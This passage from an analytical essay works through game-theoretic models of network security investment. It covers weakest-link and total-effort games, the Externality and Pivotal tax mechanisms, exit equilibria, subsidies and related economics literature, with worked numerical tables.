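g_i(x) = (Σ_j exp(−ρ x_j))^(1/ρ) + c x_i

The table gives the approximate minimum of two efforts. The true minimum is 1 in both columns.

| ρ | Efforts 1 and 2 | Efforts 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.687 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.861 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

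The approximation is accurate when one effort is clearly the lowest and less accurate when efforts are equal. With N equal efforts, it falls short of the true minimum by (ln N)/ρ, which multiplies everyone's expected loss by N^(1/ρ). Each additional user therefore adds some risk, even one as well protected as the rest.

At ρ = 1, the extra risk is realistic for some networks, because the expected loss is then the sum of exp(−x_j) over all users. If these terms are small, the sum is close to the chance that at least one of several independently defended machines fails. At high values of ρ, where the formula is supposed to represent a weakest link, the extra risk is a by-product of the smoothing.

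### The optimum and the exit equilibrium

Let S stand for the sum Σ_j exp(−ρ x_j). One more unit of effort from user i saves each user exp(−ρ x_i) S^(1/ρ − 1). At the social optimum, the combined saving of all N users equals the price of the unit:

N exp(−ρ x_i) S^(1/ρ − 1) = c

All users make the same effort, so S = N exp(−ρ x*), and the condition reduces to S^(1/ρ) = c. Each user's expected loss is therefore c, and the optimal effort is

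x* = ln(1/c) + (ln N)/ρ

Now suppose that user i leaves the scheme. The other N − 1 users go on counting one another's losses, while the leaver counts only its own:

(N − 1) exp(−ρ x̂_j) S^(1/ρ − 1) = c for each remaining user j

exp(−ρ x̂_i) S^(1/ρ − 1) = c for the leaver

Together, these equations mean that the leaver contributes as much to S as all the remaining users combined. S is therefore 2 exp(−ρ x̂_i), and everyone's expected loss comes to 2c, twice the loss at the optimum. The efforts are

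x̂_i = ln(1/c) − (1 − 1/ρ) ln 2

x̂_j = x̂_i + ln(N − 1)/ρ

For any ρ above 1, the users who remain after someone leaves also make less effort than at the optimum, because extra effort is worth less when another user does too little.

The next table uses ρ = 10 and the dollar amounts from the star network, where a unit of effort costs $50 and the expected loss from a single unprotected machine is $1,000.

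| | 10 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Effort at the optimum | 3.23 | 3.46 |
| Cost to each user at the optimum | $211.30 | $222.81 |
| Leaver's effort | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Leaver's cost | $218.60 | $218.60 |
| Effort of each remaining user | 2.59 | 2.83 |
| Cost to each remaining user | $229.58 | $241.57 |

Leaving always raises a user's expected loss by $50, from $50 to $100. It saves $42.70 on effort in the network of 10 and $54.22 in the network of 100, so the user stays in the smaller network but leaves the larger one.

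### The largest tax a user accepts

A user who stays bears c(1 + x*) plus the tax, and one who leaves bears c(2 + x̂_i). The largest acceptable tax is the difference between the costs before tax:

t_i ≤ c[1 + (1/ρ) ln(2^(1−ρ)/N)]

All users have the same limit. If it is negative, every one of them needs a reward to stay, and no scheme can pay for itself. This happens when

N > e^ρ 2^(1−ρ)

The table shows the largest network that avoids this deficit and the largest tax each user will accept in networks of three sizes. A negative figure is the smallest reward that keeps a user in the scheme.

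| ρ | Largest network without a deficit | 10 users | 100 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −$65.13 | −$180.26 | −$295.39 |
| 5 | 9 | −$0.75 | −$23.78 | −$46.80 |
| 10 | 43 | $7.30 | −$4.22 | −$15.73 |
| 20 | 925 | $11.32 | $5.56 | −$0.19 |
| Limit as ρ rises | None | $15.34 | $15.34 | $15.34 |

### Why only one of the two mechanisms works in small networks

In a footnote, Naghizadeh and Liu add that the Externality mechanism, which charges users for the protection they receive, achieves all three aims in networks up to this threshold. The Pivotal mechanism, which pays users for the costs their presence saves others, runs a deficit in networks of every size.

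At the optimum, each unit of anyone's effort saves every user c/N, and the Externality mechanism charges every user that amount for it. The N users supply N x* units, so each pays c x*. Each user is also refunded c x* for their own effort, so the net tax is zero. Users accept a zero tax as long as the network is no larger than the threshold.

The Pivotal tax works out as

t_i = −(N − 1) c [1 − (1 − 1/ρ) ln 2 − (1/ρ) ln(N/(N − 1))]

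The two terms subtracted inside the brackets never add up to more than ln 2, or 0.69, so the tax is always a payment to the user. In the network of 10 with ρ = 10, one user's departure would raise each remaining user's cost by $18.28, and the mechanism pays the user the sum of all nine increases, $164.53. Every user's departure would have the same effect, so the mechanism owes the 10 users $1,645.34 in total and collects nothing. Yet these users would stay without a reward, and would even pay up to $7.30 each to do so.

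### How much the proof says about a true weakest link

The threshold rises by about 36% for each additional unit of ρ and has no upper limit. For any given number of identical users, a sharp enough approximation therefore removes the deficit. Naghizadeh and Liu do not examine this limit, but their formulas also show how rough the approximation must be for the proof to work. Above the threshold,

N^(1/ρ) > (e/2) × 2^(1/ρ)

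The left-hand side is the factor by which the smooth formula overstates the loss of equally protected users, compared with a true weakest link at the same efforts. The right-hand side is always above e/2, or about 1.36, so the proof applies only where the formula overstates losses by at least 36%. The proof is valid for networks in which every additional machine adds risk, but it doesn't carry over to identical users whose risk depends only on the lowest effort.

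When security is exactly the minimum of users' efforts, identical users need no tax. The optimum is the highest equilibrium, as it was for identical builders of a wall. If one user leaves, both the leaver and the others still want the same level of protection. As long as users expect one another to choose that level, a scheme without payments is optimal, balances its budget and gives nobody a reason to leave. The Pivotal mechanism would then pay no rewards, because a departure would not make the others worse off.

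The smooth model gives a different answer from the exact rule even when ρ is extremely high. In the limit, a departure leads everyone to an effort of 2.30, although 3.00 is also an equilibrium under the exact rule. The difference arises because the exact minimum has a kink where all N users make equal efforts. At that point, one more unit from a single user doesn't raise the minimum, but one unit less lowers it by one. These two values allow a range of equilibria. Only one of them remains under the smooth formula, which replaces both values with a single value in between, 1/N, however large ρ is.

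Cornes and Hartley found the same effect with their own formula for intermediate cases. As the formula approaches weakest link, the equilibrium for identical players approaches a single weakest-link equilibrium. This is usually not the best one, and it gets worse as the group grows. In one of their examples, each player has an income of 12 and gives equal weight to private spending and the public good. In the best weakest-link equilibrium, everyone contributes 6, whatever the size of the group. In the equilibrium that the intermediate cases approach, each player contributes 4 in a group of two and about 1.1 in a group of ten.

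Free riding thus arises in the smooth game, because each user pays the full price of a unit but counts only its own share of the benefit. Under an exact minimum, identical users only have to coordinate.

*Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2011) studies a weakest-link game in which players look identical beforehand but each privately learns its own cost. Even the best equilibrium is then inefficient, and letting players communicate before they choose can make them better off.

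### Unequal users under an exact minimum

Unequal users can need payments even when they coordinate perfectly, as the two unequal builders did. Caparrós and Finus study this case with an exact minimum, assuming that players always settle on the best available equilibrium. Players first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then choose the effort that is best for them jointly, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

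Agreements without payments fail because any agreement that raises the lowest effort must include the player who wants the least protection, and that player would do better outside. With payments, members have no reason to leave if their combined gain from staying, compared with each one leaving alone, is zero or more. Naghizadeh and Liu apply this test when they add up the largest taxes users accept.

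The same test shows that a true weakest link can also make every tax scheme fail. Suppose ten users each pay $50 per unit of effort, and some stand to lose $1,000 and others $200. Without a scheme, the users with less at stake limit everyone's effort to 1.39. The following figures apply the test to two such groups, again assuming that users settle on the best equilibrium after anyone leaves.

| | Nine users with $1,000 at stake, one with $200 | One user with $1,000 at stake, nine with $200 |
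|---|---|---|
| Optimal effort | 2.91 | 1.72 |
| Total compensation that low-stake users need | $37.17 | $22.84 |
| Most that high-stake users will pay in total | $0.40 | $54.60 |
| Balance | −$36.77 | $31.76 |

In the first group, a high-stake user who leaves hardly affects the outcome. The other eight still pay the low-stake user to make an effort of 2.90, down from 2.91, and the leaver matches it. Leaving saves the user's contribution to the payment but no effort, since a user who made less effort would become the weakest link. Each high-stake user would therefore pay at most about $0.04 to stay. If the alternative were no scheme, the same user would pay up to $119.35.

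In the second group, the only high-stake user cannot leave the payment to anyone else, because the other nine would return to 1.39 if it left. It therefore pays, and the scheme has money to spare. This agrees with Caparrós and Finus's finding that agreements tend to be more stable when the levels of protection players would choose alone are positively skewed, with most low and a few much higher.

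In the first group, a smaller agreement can achieve about 95% of the saving that the full scheme would bring. One high-stake user pays the low-stake user at least $21.60 to raise its effort to 2.48, and the other eight match that effort without contributing to the payment. Caparrós and Finus prove that, with payments, unequal players always have at least one stable agreement that raises the lowest effort and leaves nobody worse off. However, each high-stake user would rather have one of the others pay, and the model does not determine which one will.

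Whether a tax scheme can keep unequal users from leaving depends on which equilibrium they expect after a departure, as well as on their costs and losses. If the high-stake users in the first group believed that everyone would return to an effort of 1.39 after any departure, they would all stay, and together they would pay far more than the $37.17 needed. That drop in effort is also an equilibrium when security depends on exactly the lowest effort.

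## Equal users who depend on one another more or less

When efforts add up and all users are identical, nobody holds a central position and nobody has less at stake than the rest. The outcome then depends on how much of a user's protection comes from its own effort. To study this, Naghizadeh and Liu give a user's own effort the weight a and every other user's effort the weight 1:

g_i(x) = exp(−a x_i − Σ_{j≠i} x_j) + c x_i

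The number a measures self-dependence, and a = 1 gives the ordinary total-effort model. When a is above 1, a user's own effort protects it more than the same effort by anyone else, as with companies whose own firewalls stop most attacks. When a is below 1, each user benefits more from a neighbour's effort than from an equal effort of its own. For example, an internet provider that filters harmful traffic leaving its network mostly protects other providers' customers. The price c is always below a, so that an unprotected user on its own would find some effort worthwhile.

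### How far users fall short

If all users make the same effort x, each one's loss is exp(−(a + N − 1)x). In equilibrium, a user stops when one more unit saves that user exactly what it costs:

a exp(−(a + N − 1)x) = c, which gives x = ln(a/c)/(a + N − 1)

At the optimum, the unit's benefit to the other N − 1 users counts as well:

(a + N − 1) exp(−(a + N − 1)x) = c, which gives x* = ln((a + N − 1)/c)/(a + N − 1)

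Each user's effort therefore falls short of the optimum by ln(1 + (N − 1)/a)/(a + N − 1). Each user's expected loss is c/a in equilibrium and c/(a + N − 1) at the optimum, so equilibrium losses are 1 + (N − 1)/a times the optimal ones. Neither the shortfall nor this ratio depends on the price of effort.

When a is above 1, this symmetric equilibrium is the only one, so Naghizadeh and Liu's figure is also the price of anarchy in the usual sense. If only some users invested, the others would get too little protection from them and would start investing too.

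In an example with six users, c = 1, which means that a unit of effort costs as much as an unprotected user stands to lose. At a = 2, each user bears a cost of 0.599 in equilibrium, 42% more than the 0.421 at the optimum. At a = 10, the equilibrium cost is 0.254, only about 2.5% more than the optimal 0.247.

Greater independence is only part of the reason for this drop. Raising a while keeping c fixed also makes self-protection cheaper, since each unit does more for the user who buys it. Holding c/a at 0.1, its value in the second case, separates the two effects. At a = 2, c is then 0.2 and the equilibrium cost is 27% above the optimum. Cheaper protection thus reduces the excess from 42% to 27%, and greater independence accounts for the rest of the drop.

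A lower price reduces the excess cost even though it leaves the gap in effort unchanged. At a = 2, reducing c from 1 to 0.05 cuts the excess cost from 42% to 21%, because spending then makes up more of the total cost and users who underinvest save some of that spending.

### Limits on the price of anarchy

*How Bad Are Selfish Investments in Network Security?* (Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand, 2011) proves an upper limit on the price of anarchy in weighted total-effort games. For identical users, the limit is 1 + (N − 1)/a. In the exponential case, this follows from the formulas above. Equilibrium losses are exactly 1 + (N − 1)/a times optimal losses, and equilibrium spending is lower than optimal spending, so the total cost at equilibrium is at most that multiple of the optimal total. The table compares the limit with the actual price of anarchy for a = 6 and c = 1.

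| Number of users | Price of anarchy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 4.17 |
| 100 | 3.41 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 167.5 |

The limit is far too high to use as an estimate, but it correctly shows that large groups are dangerous when each user's security depends little on their own effort. Even users whose own effort counts six times as much as a neighbour's do very badly in a group of 1,000, because the small effects of their effort on the 999 others add up to far more than its effect on themselves.

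*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) gives a limit that depends on the defenders' total security budget, B, instead of the number of users. The defenders have fixed budgets and may misjudge probabilities, but their true expected cost in the worst equilibrium is at most exp(B) times the optimum. The limit rises from 2.7 times the optimum when B is 1 to 148 times when B is 5, presumably because defenders with more money can also misspend more.

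Both limits apply to users who can adjust their protection by degrees. When users can only choose whether or not to protect themselves, and infections spread from one user to the next, the incentives may be reversed. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) distinguishes strong protection, which makes a user immune, from weak protection, which stops direct attacks but not infections from neighbours.

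Suppose that users in a large random network have four neighbours on average, that each infected user has a 25% chance of infecting a given neighbour, and that a direct attack succeeds against 20% of unprotected users. By Lelarge and Bolot's formulas, strong protection is worth 53% of the potential loss to the first user who buys it, but only 20% to the last, because by then no neighbours are infected. This fall in value is the free-rider problem of the total-effort model.

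Now suppose protection is weak and only reduces the success rate of direct attacks to 2%. It is worth 0.11 to the first buyer and 0.15 to the last, because a user whose neighbours are infected will probably catch the infection anyway. At a price of 0.12, there are two equilibria, one in which nobody buys and one in which everybody does. The cost per user is 0.53 in the first and 0.31 in the second, so the price of anarchy is about 1.7.

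Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, also finds that when the quality of protection aligns all users' incentives towards better security, they typically face a coordination problem with a very high price of anarchy. A low price of anarchy in the self-dependence model therefore does not guarantee a low one in networks where infections spread.

### Leaving when a user's own effort counts most

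To see whether a tax scheme could close the gap, a designer again has to work out what happens after a user leaves. When a is above 1, there is only one exit equilibrium for any given a, c and N. The leaver makes no effort if

(1 + (N − 2)/a)^(N − 1) > (a/c)^(a − 1)

and some effort if the inequality is reversed. With six users and c = 1, the change comes at a self-dependence of about 3.75. At a = 6 and c = 1, a leaver still makes some effort in a group of ten but none in a group of 11, where the others provide enough protection.

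As in the weakest-link case, identical users pay no net tax under the Externality mechanism, so each compares its cost at the optimum with its cost if it leaves. At a = 2, leaving cuts the cost from 0.42 to 0.22. The leaver stops investing, while the other five raise their efforts from 0.278 to 0.299 each. At a = 10, leaving cuts the cost only from 0.247 to 0.241. The leaver reduces its effort from 0.181 to 0.141, and the others hardly change theirs.

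Naghizadeh and Liu prove that users always gain by leaving the Externality mechanism when a is above 1, and that the Pivotal mechanism always runs a deficit. The first result requires at least three users. With only two, if one leaves, the other has nobody to cooperate with, so both return to the unregulated equilibrium and the user who left is worse off.

The same calculation rules out every other tax scheme for three or more users, because every user would need a reward to stay. The next table gives the figures for six users and c = 1, with group totals in the last three columns.

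| a | Cost per user without a scheme | Cost per user at the optimum | Leaver's cost | Saving from the optimum | Smallest subsidy that keeps everyone in | Pivotal deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.421 | 0.225 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.385 | 0.249 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.287 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.080 |

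Naghizadeh and Liu conclude that the two mechanisms come closest to working when users have the least need for them. As each user's security depends more on their own effort, the deficit and the incentive to leave both shrink, but so does the saving. Cheaper effort and smaller groups have the same effect.

However, the mechanisms do not really improve relative to the saving. The Pivotal deficit is 1.2 times the saving at a = 2 and 2.1 times at a = 10. Even the smallest sufficient subsidy is larger than the saving in the first three rows and about equal to it in the last.

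Outside money achieved much more in the star network, where only the centre needed a large payment. Equal users can all threaten to leave, so they all need a large payment. The users receive the subsidy, so it is not wasted, but a sponsor at a = 2 would have to raise 1.18 to produce a saving of 1.07. An industry association would probably decline to fund this, and a government would have to consider what it costs to raise the money.

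### Leaving when others' efforts count most

When a is below 1, users may divide the work unequally even without a scheme, because an idle user gets more protection from the others' efforts than the users making those efforts do. With three users, a = 0.5 and c = 0.01, there are equilibria in which all three invest equally, only two invest, or only one does. The group's total cost is about 0.107 when all three invest equally (0.036 each), 0.098 when two invest and 0.099 when one does, compared with 0.078 at the optimum. Naghizadeh and Liu cite a similar finding by the economists Bramoullé and Kranton, that equilibria with a few specialists may be better for the group than those in which everyone contributes.

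Each of the three users bears a cost of 0.026 inside the Externality mechanism. If one of them leaves, any of the three exit equilibria in the table can also follow. The leaver relies on the other two users in the lenient equilibrium, while they rely on the leaver in the harsh one.

| Exit equilibrium | Leaver's effort | Effort of each remaining user | Leaver's cost | Cost to each remaining user | Pivotal tax per user |
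|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 3.34 | 0.001 | 0.040 | −0.028 |
| Middle | 3.32 | 1.13 | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Harsh | 7.82 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.0004 | 0.051 |

If users expect the lenient outcome, they leave the Externality mechanism, and the Pivotal mechanism runs a deficit. If they expect either of the other two outcomes, they stay and both mechanisms work. Naghizadeh and Liu describe these successes as an exchange of favours, in which each user invests more because the others do.

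The middle equilibrium is unlikely to last. If the leaver invests slightly less than 3.32, the other two invest more to compensate, so the leaver has reason to cut back further, until the group reaches the lenient outcome. A slight increase by the leaver leads to the harsh outcome instead. The model has this instability whenever a is below 1.

The lenient equilibrium exists for every a below 1, but the other two exist only if

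(1 + (N − 2)/a)^a < (a/c)^(1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.01, this holds for groups of up to 26. In larger groups, the remaining users together have so much at stake that they would invest even if the leaver were making an effort of 7.82. With three users and the same c, the condition fails once a rises above about 0.85. Low self-dependence therefore makes a self-financing scheme possible mainly in small groups, and even there users must expect the right outcome.

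A harsh outcome for leavers can also make a scheme too profitable for the designer. Under the Pivotal mechanism, each user would pay a tax of 0.051 and bear a total cost of 0.077. That is less than the 0.098 it would bear as a leaver, but more than twice the 0.036 it would bear in the symmetric equilibrium without a scheme. Voluntary participation therefore holds but individual rationality fails, even though individual rationality is normally the weaker condition. The designer would collect a surplus of 0.154 from users who would be better off without the scheme.

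### Whether the harsh threat is credible

The remaining users would benefit from punishing a leaver here, whereas in the star network it would also have hurt them. Each would bear a cost of 0.0004 in the harsh equilibrium, compared with 0.040 in the lenient one and 0.026 inside the scheme. Once the leaver is investing 7.82, the remaining users have no reason to resume their own efforts.

The difficulty is getting the leaver to invest first. If the leaver has stopped investing and the others stop too, everyone bears the full potential loss of 1. Each side wants the other to invest, and whichever can first commit to zero effort gets its way. The leaver's best reply to such a commitment from the other two users is to invest 7.82, while their best reply to one from the leaver is to invest 3.34 each.

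The rules of a scheme can affect who commits first. A contract could require notice of departure and stop all shared spending on the day the notice expires, which would favour the remaining users. If a member instead stops maintaining its systems and the others discover this months later, that member has already committed itself to the lenient outcome.

People do not always use the chance to commit. When Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) let participants in an experiment influence the order of moves, the participants tended to delay their contributions. Those who placed a high value on the public good avoided committing early to a low contribution. A departure might therefore lead to a period in which both sides wait. With these numbers, the leaver's loss from one period without any protection is about ten times the difference between the harsh and lenient outcomes.

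Users who expect the lenient outcome may instead hurry to leave. McEvoy's *Not It* studies voluntary coalitions that can provide a public good without everyone's participation. In theory, users race to opt out first, leaving the others to bear the cost. In the example, the first user to leave would pay 0.001, and the other two would pay 0.040 each.

### Schemes that last for many periods

For repeated games, Naghizadeh and Liu suggest punishing a user who leaves by choosing exit equilibria that are worse for that user. In the three-user example, this can deter even users with very little patience. Suppose that a leaver gets the lenient outcome for one period and the group then switches to the harsh one for good. Leaving lowers the user's costs by 0.025 in the first period and raises them by 0.072 in every later one. A user therefore stays if it weights each period's costs at least 26% as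 heavily as the previous period's.

But the remaining users might welcome a departure, because under the harsh outcome the user who left does all the work and each of the others saves about 0.026 per period. A majority could try to push one user out by making membership unpleasant or by disputing whether that user had kept the rules. A scheme that relies on this punishment therefore needs clear rules about what counts as leaving.

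When a is above 1, there is no harsher exit equilibrium, but users can threaten to dissolve the scheme and return to the unregulated equilibrium if anyone leaves, as in the star. With six users and a = 2, a leaver would gain 0.196 in the first period and lose 0.178 in each later one. This deters leaving if users weight each period's costs at least 52% as heavily as the previous period's. At a = 10, the threshold is 49%.

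At a = 2, carrying out this threat would raise the cost to each of the five remaining users from 0.465 to 0.599, so they would be tempted to forgive the leaver and go on cooperating. At a = 10, dissolving the scheme would cost each of them only 0.004 more, which makes the threat easier to believe, but the scheme also brings them little benefit.

One partner's departure may also prompt others to leave, even without an agreement to punish it. *Strategic Exits in Stochastic Partnerships* (Xu, 2023) models partners who can leave at any time and still benefit as long as others contribute. A partner considering leaving must weigh the free ride against the risk that others will leave as well. Xu finds that higher output can make every partner worse off, because it encourages free riding. A security scheme might face the same problem if members took its success to mean that their contributions weren't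 needed.

Farhadi, Tavafoghi and colleagues (2017), in *A Dynamic Incentive Mechanism for Security in Networks of Interdependent Agents*, show another way that time can help, without punishments. In their model, each user privately knows whether its system is safe, and a network manager can protect one user per period. The manager asks all users for reports and checks each report against what the user's neighbours report in the following period. If all the users whom a given user could infect then report trouble, the manager takes this as a sign that the user was unsafe. Payments depend on that sign and on the other users' reports, so users gain nothing by lying about their own state.

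These payments alone would create a large deficit, because they pay each user an amount equal to the value that all the others receive. Farhadi and colleagues cover the deficit with an entry fee equal, on average, to the expected future subsidies. They prove that users who are patient enough will join voluntarily, and contrast this with the impossibility result for schemes that run only once.

The two results do contrast, but they concern different problems. The budget in the dynamic scheme balances only on average, so the manager needs reserves for bad years. More importantly, the manager does all the protecting and only has to find out where it is needed. In Naghizadeh and Liu's games, the users must make the effort themselves, and they are tempted to leave because they could then stop making it.

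## Unequal users: those who rely on others, and one on whom all rely

The identical users in the previous section paid no net tax under the Externality mechanism. When users differ, those who benefit from others' effort pay those who make the effort. Naghizadeh and Liu study two such cases. In the first, some users get more protection from their own effort than from an equal effort by a neighbour, and others get less. In the second, one user's effort protects everybody more than anyone else's does.

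### Self-dependent and reliant users

A user is self-dependent if its own effort has a weight a_1 above 1 in its protection, and reliant if that weight is a_2, below 1. Each user's effort has weight 1 in every other user's protection. For example, eight self-dependent companies with good firewalls might share a network with two reliant internet providers that filter outgoing traffic.

At the social optimum, only the self-dependent users invest. Suppose a self-dependent user takes over a unit of effort from a reliant user. The self-dependent user now gets a_1 units of protection from that effort instead of 1, and the reliant user gets 1 instead of a_2. Both are safer, while the cost and everyone else's protection stay the same.

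With N_1 self-dependent and N_2 reliant users, the optimal effort x of each self-dependent user solves

(a_1 + N_1 − 1) exp(−(a_1 + N_1 − 1)x) + N_2 exp(−N_1 x) = c

The first term is what one more unit of effort saves the self-dependent users, and the second is what it saves the reliant ones. The equation generally has no closed-form solution, so Naghizadeh and Liu solve it numerically. Their simulations use eight self-dependent and two reliant users, a price of c = 0.05, and values of a_1 from 1 to 10. The table uses a_1 = 2 and, as before, a potential loss of $1,000 per user and a cost of $50 per unit of effort.

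| | Each self-dependent user | Each reliant user |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without a scheme | $45.49 | $37.67 |
| Cost at the optimum, before taxes | $34.70 | $7.28 |
| Externality tax | −$8.96 | $35.85 |
| Cost after leaving, a_2 = 0.9 | $8.29 | $8.40 |
| Cost after leaving, a_2 = 0.1, harsh outcome | $8.29 | $846.57 |
| Pivotal tax, a_2 = 0.9 | −$28.01 | $0.53 |
| Pivotal tax, a_2 = 0.1, harsh outcome | −$28.01 | $276.09 |

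The first row describes the equilibrium in which only the self-dependent users invest, at 0.41 units each. At the optimum they invest 0.62 each, and the total cost falls from $439.28 to $292.17.

Under both mechanisms, the reliant users pay and the self-dependent users receive payments. The Externality mechanism charges each reliant user $35.85 but reduces their expected loss by only $30.38, so they would be better off without it. It charges them for all 4.92 units of effort that the others make, although the others would have made 3.28 of those units anyway.

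### What happens when a reliant user leaves

A reliant user who leaves a scheme can always keep relying on the others, which is the lenient outcome described in the previous section. The harsh outcome, in which everyone else relies on the one who left, may also be possible.

A reliant user investing alone would make an effort of ln(a_2/c)/a_2. The other nine users can stop investing only if this effort is at least ln((a_1 + N − 2)/c), which is 5.30 in the example. The effort is 6.93 at a_2 = 0.1, so the harsh outcome is possible, but only 3.21 at a_2 = 0.9, which rules it out. A low a_2 makes the harsh outcome possible because a user who gets little protection from each unit of its own effort needs many units, and those units protect its neighbours well.

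With a_1 = 2, the harsh outcome exists when a_2 is between about 0.07 and 0.39. Below that range, the leaver benefits so little from effort that it would not exert enough for the others to rely on.

If users expect the harsh outcome, the Pivotal mechanism collects $276.09 from each reliant user and pays $28.01 to each self-dependent user, which leaves a surplus of about $328. The mechanism charges each reliant user the amount the others would save if that user left. Under Naghizadeh and Liu's tax formula, the others' costs would fall from $284.88 to $8.79, because the leaver would be doing all the work. Naghizadeh and Liu's explanation of the high tax contradicts this formula, since they say the others' costs would rise considerably if a reliant user left.

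The surplus therefore does not show that the scheme is good. The optimum saves the ten users $147 in total, but the designer takes $328 from them. Each reliant user bears $283 inside the scheme, compared with $38 if there were no scheme, and stays only because it expects to bear $847 if it leaves. The lenient outcome is also an equilibrium at a_2 = 0.1, and it seems more likely if the others are already investing when a user leaves.

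At a_2 = 0.9, only the lenient outcome remains. A reliant user would pay at most $1.12 to stay, while each self-dependent user must be paid at least $26.41 to stay, since it too can leave and rely on the rest. The Pivotal mechanism runs a deficit of about $223. By the same calculation as for the star network, any other tax scheme that kept everyone in would run a deficit of at least $209.

Self-dependent users become easier to keep in the Externality mechanism as a_1 rises. Above about 3.8, a self-dependent user who leaves has to continue investing, because the others no longer protect it well enough. At a_1 = 5, it bears costs of $12.85 inside the mechanism and $15.93 outside, so it stays. If a_2 is 0.1 and reliant users expect the harsh outcome, they stay as well, and the mechanism meets all three of the designer's aims. But the reliant users then bear costs of $75.94 each, compared with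 $46.42 without a mechanism.

### One dominant user

In the second case, a unit of effort by user 1 has weight a, above 1, in everyone's protection, including its own. All other efforts have weight 1. User i's cost is

g_i(x) = exp(−a x_1 − x_2 − … − x_N) + c x_i

Naghizadeh and Liu write the weight as a_1j in their text, which would mean that others protect user 1 unusually well. Their cost function instead requires a_i1 = a, and their results follow from the cost function.

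User 1 is in effect a cheaper builder in Varian's total-effort model. It buys a unit of protection for the whole group at a price of c/a, while everyone else pays c. Only user 1 should therefore invest, until

aN exp(−a x_1) = c, which gives x_1 = ln(aN/c)/a

Without a scheme, user 1 considers only its own loss and invests only ln(a/c)/a. The others invest nothing, because they would be content with less protection than user 1 already provides.

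If one of the others leaves a scheme, user 1 goes on investing but counts one fewer loss, so its effort falls only to ln(a(N − 1)/c)/a. If user 1 leaves, the remaining N − 1 users still count one another's losses and want total protection of ln((N − 1)/c), while user 1 counts only its own loss and wants ln(a/c). Each side would rather the other invested, and the side that wants more protection ends up providing all of it. User 1 can therefore leave and rely on the others if a < N − 1, but has to go on investing if a > N − 1.

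Naghizadeh and Liu show that neither of their mechanisms achieves all three aims on either side of the switch. The model also rules out every other tax scheme, although they do not carry out this calculation. Above the switch, the largest tax that user 1 would accept is its cost after leaving minus its cost at the optimum:

t_1 ≤ (c/a)[1 + ln(a/c)] − (c/a)[1/N + ln(aN/c)] = (c/a)(1 − 1/N − ln N)

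Each of the others would accept at most

t_j ≤ c/(a(N − 1)) − c/(aN) = c/(aN(N − 1))

The N − 1 others together would therefore pay at most c/(aN), and adding user 1's limit gives

Σ_i t_i ≤ (c/a)(1 − ln N)

This limit is negative for N ≥ 3. It is the star network's limit with c replaced by c/a, so a more dominant user reduces the shortfall but never removes it. Below the switch, the corresponding limit is c/(N − 1) − (c/a) ln(aN/c), which is also negative for N ≥ 3. The next table gives the amounts for ten users.

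| Weight a | Who invests if user 1 leaves | Saving from the optimum | Smallest subsidy that keeps everyone in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The other nine | $167.44 | $144.23 |
| 5 | The other nine | $66.97 | $63.52 |
| 8 | The other nine | $41.86 | $40.56 |
| 10 | User 1 | $33.49 | $6.51 |
| 20 | User 1 | $16.74 | $3.26 |

Just below the switch, a sponsor would have to contribute almost as much as the scheme saves. Above it, a dollar of subsidy yields about five dollars of savings, because user 1 can no longer threaten to do nothing. Increasing a further does not improve this ratio, because it makes user 1's effort cheaper, which shrinks the saving and the shortfall in the same proportion.

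The Pivotal mechanism still needs far more than the minimum. At a = 10, it pays user 1 $40.50 and collects less than three cents from each of the others. (Naghizadeh and Liu's appendix shows the others receiving a reward, because of an error in the formula.) The Externality mechanism charges each of the others $3.80. Each would then bear a total cost of $4.30, which is less than the $5.00 without a scheme but far more than the $0.56 it would bear if it left the scheme.

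### Specialists and free riders in other networks

In both cases, some users make all the effort and the rest make none. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) found in *Public goods in networks* that every social network has an equilibrium of this kind, and that many networks have no other. In their model, a user benefits equally from its own effort and from that of each neighbour. The users who contribute, called specialists, each make the effort they would make alone. No two specialists are neighbours, and everyone else has at least one specialist as a neighbour. Both equilibria of the star network fit this description.

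Bramoullé and Kranton also found that a new link can make the group worse off, because it gives a contributor a reason to stop. Suppose two separate stars each have a centre and three leaves, with the same $1,000 and $50 as before. In the best equilibrium, both centres invest 3.00 and the total cost is about $700. If the centres are then linked, each would rather rely on the other. At least one stops investing, its three leaves have to protect themselves, and the total cost of the best equilibrium rises to about $949. If a planner chose everyone's effort, the link could only lower the total cost.

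Whether users specialise also depends on stability. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011) show in *Strategic Interaction and Networks* that the lowest eigenvalue of a network matrix determines whether there is one equilibrium or whether every stable equilibrium has some inactive users. For the identical users of the previous section, the lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of dependence weights is a − 1. This is also how much a user's protection changes when that user adds one unit of effort and another user cuts one. When a − 1 is negative, equal efforts are unstable, as the previous section described, and the two users' efforts diverge until one of them makes none.

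When protection flows in only one direction, there may be no equilibrium with specialists. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, describe three users in a circle, each protected by the one before. If the first invests, the second relies on it, so the third has to invest, and then the first has no reason to continue. In the only equilibrium, each user makes half the effort it would make alone. With the usual prices, this costs the group $375. If one link works in both directions, a single specialist can protect the other two, and the total falls to $300.

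Chains without circles are simpler because they have exactly one equilibrium with specialists, as Huang and colleagues show. If firm 3 depends on firm 2 and firm 2 depends on firm 1, firm 1 has to invest. Firm 2 relies on firm 1 and doesn't invest, so firm 3 has to. A firm's risk can therefore depend on whether its supplier has a good supplier of its own.

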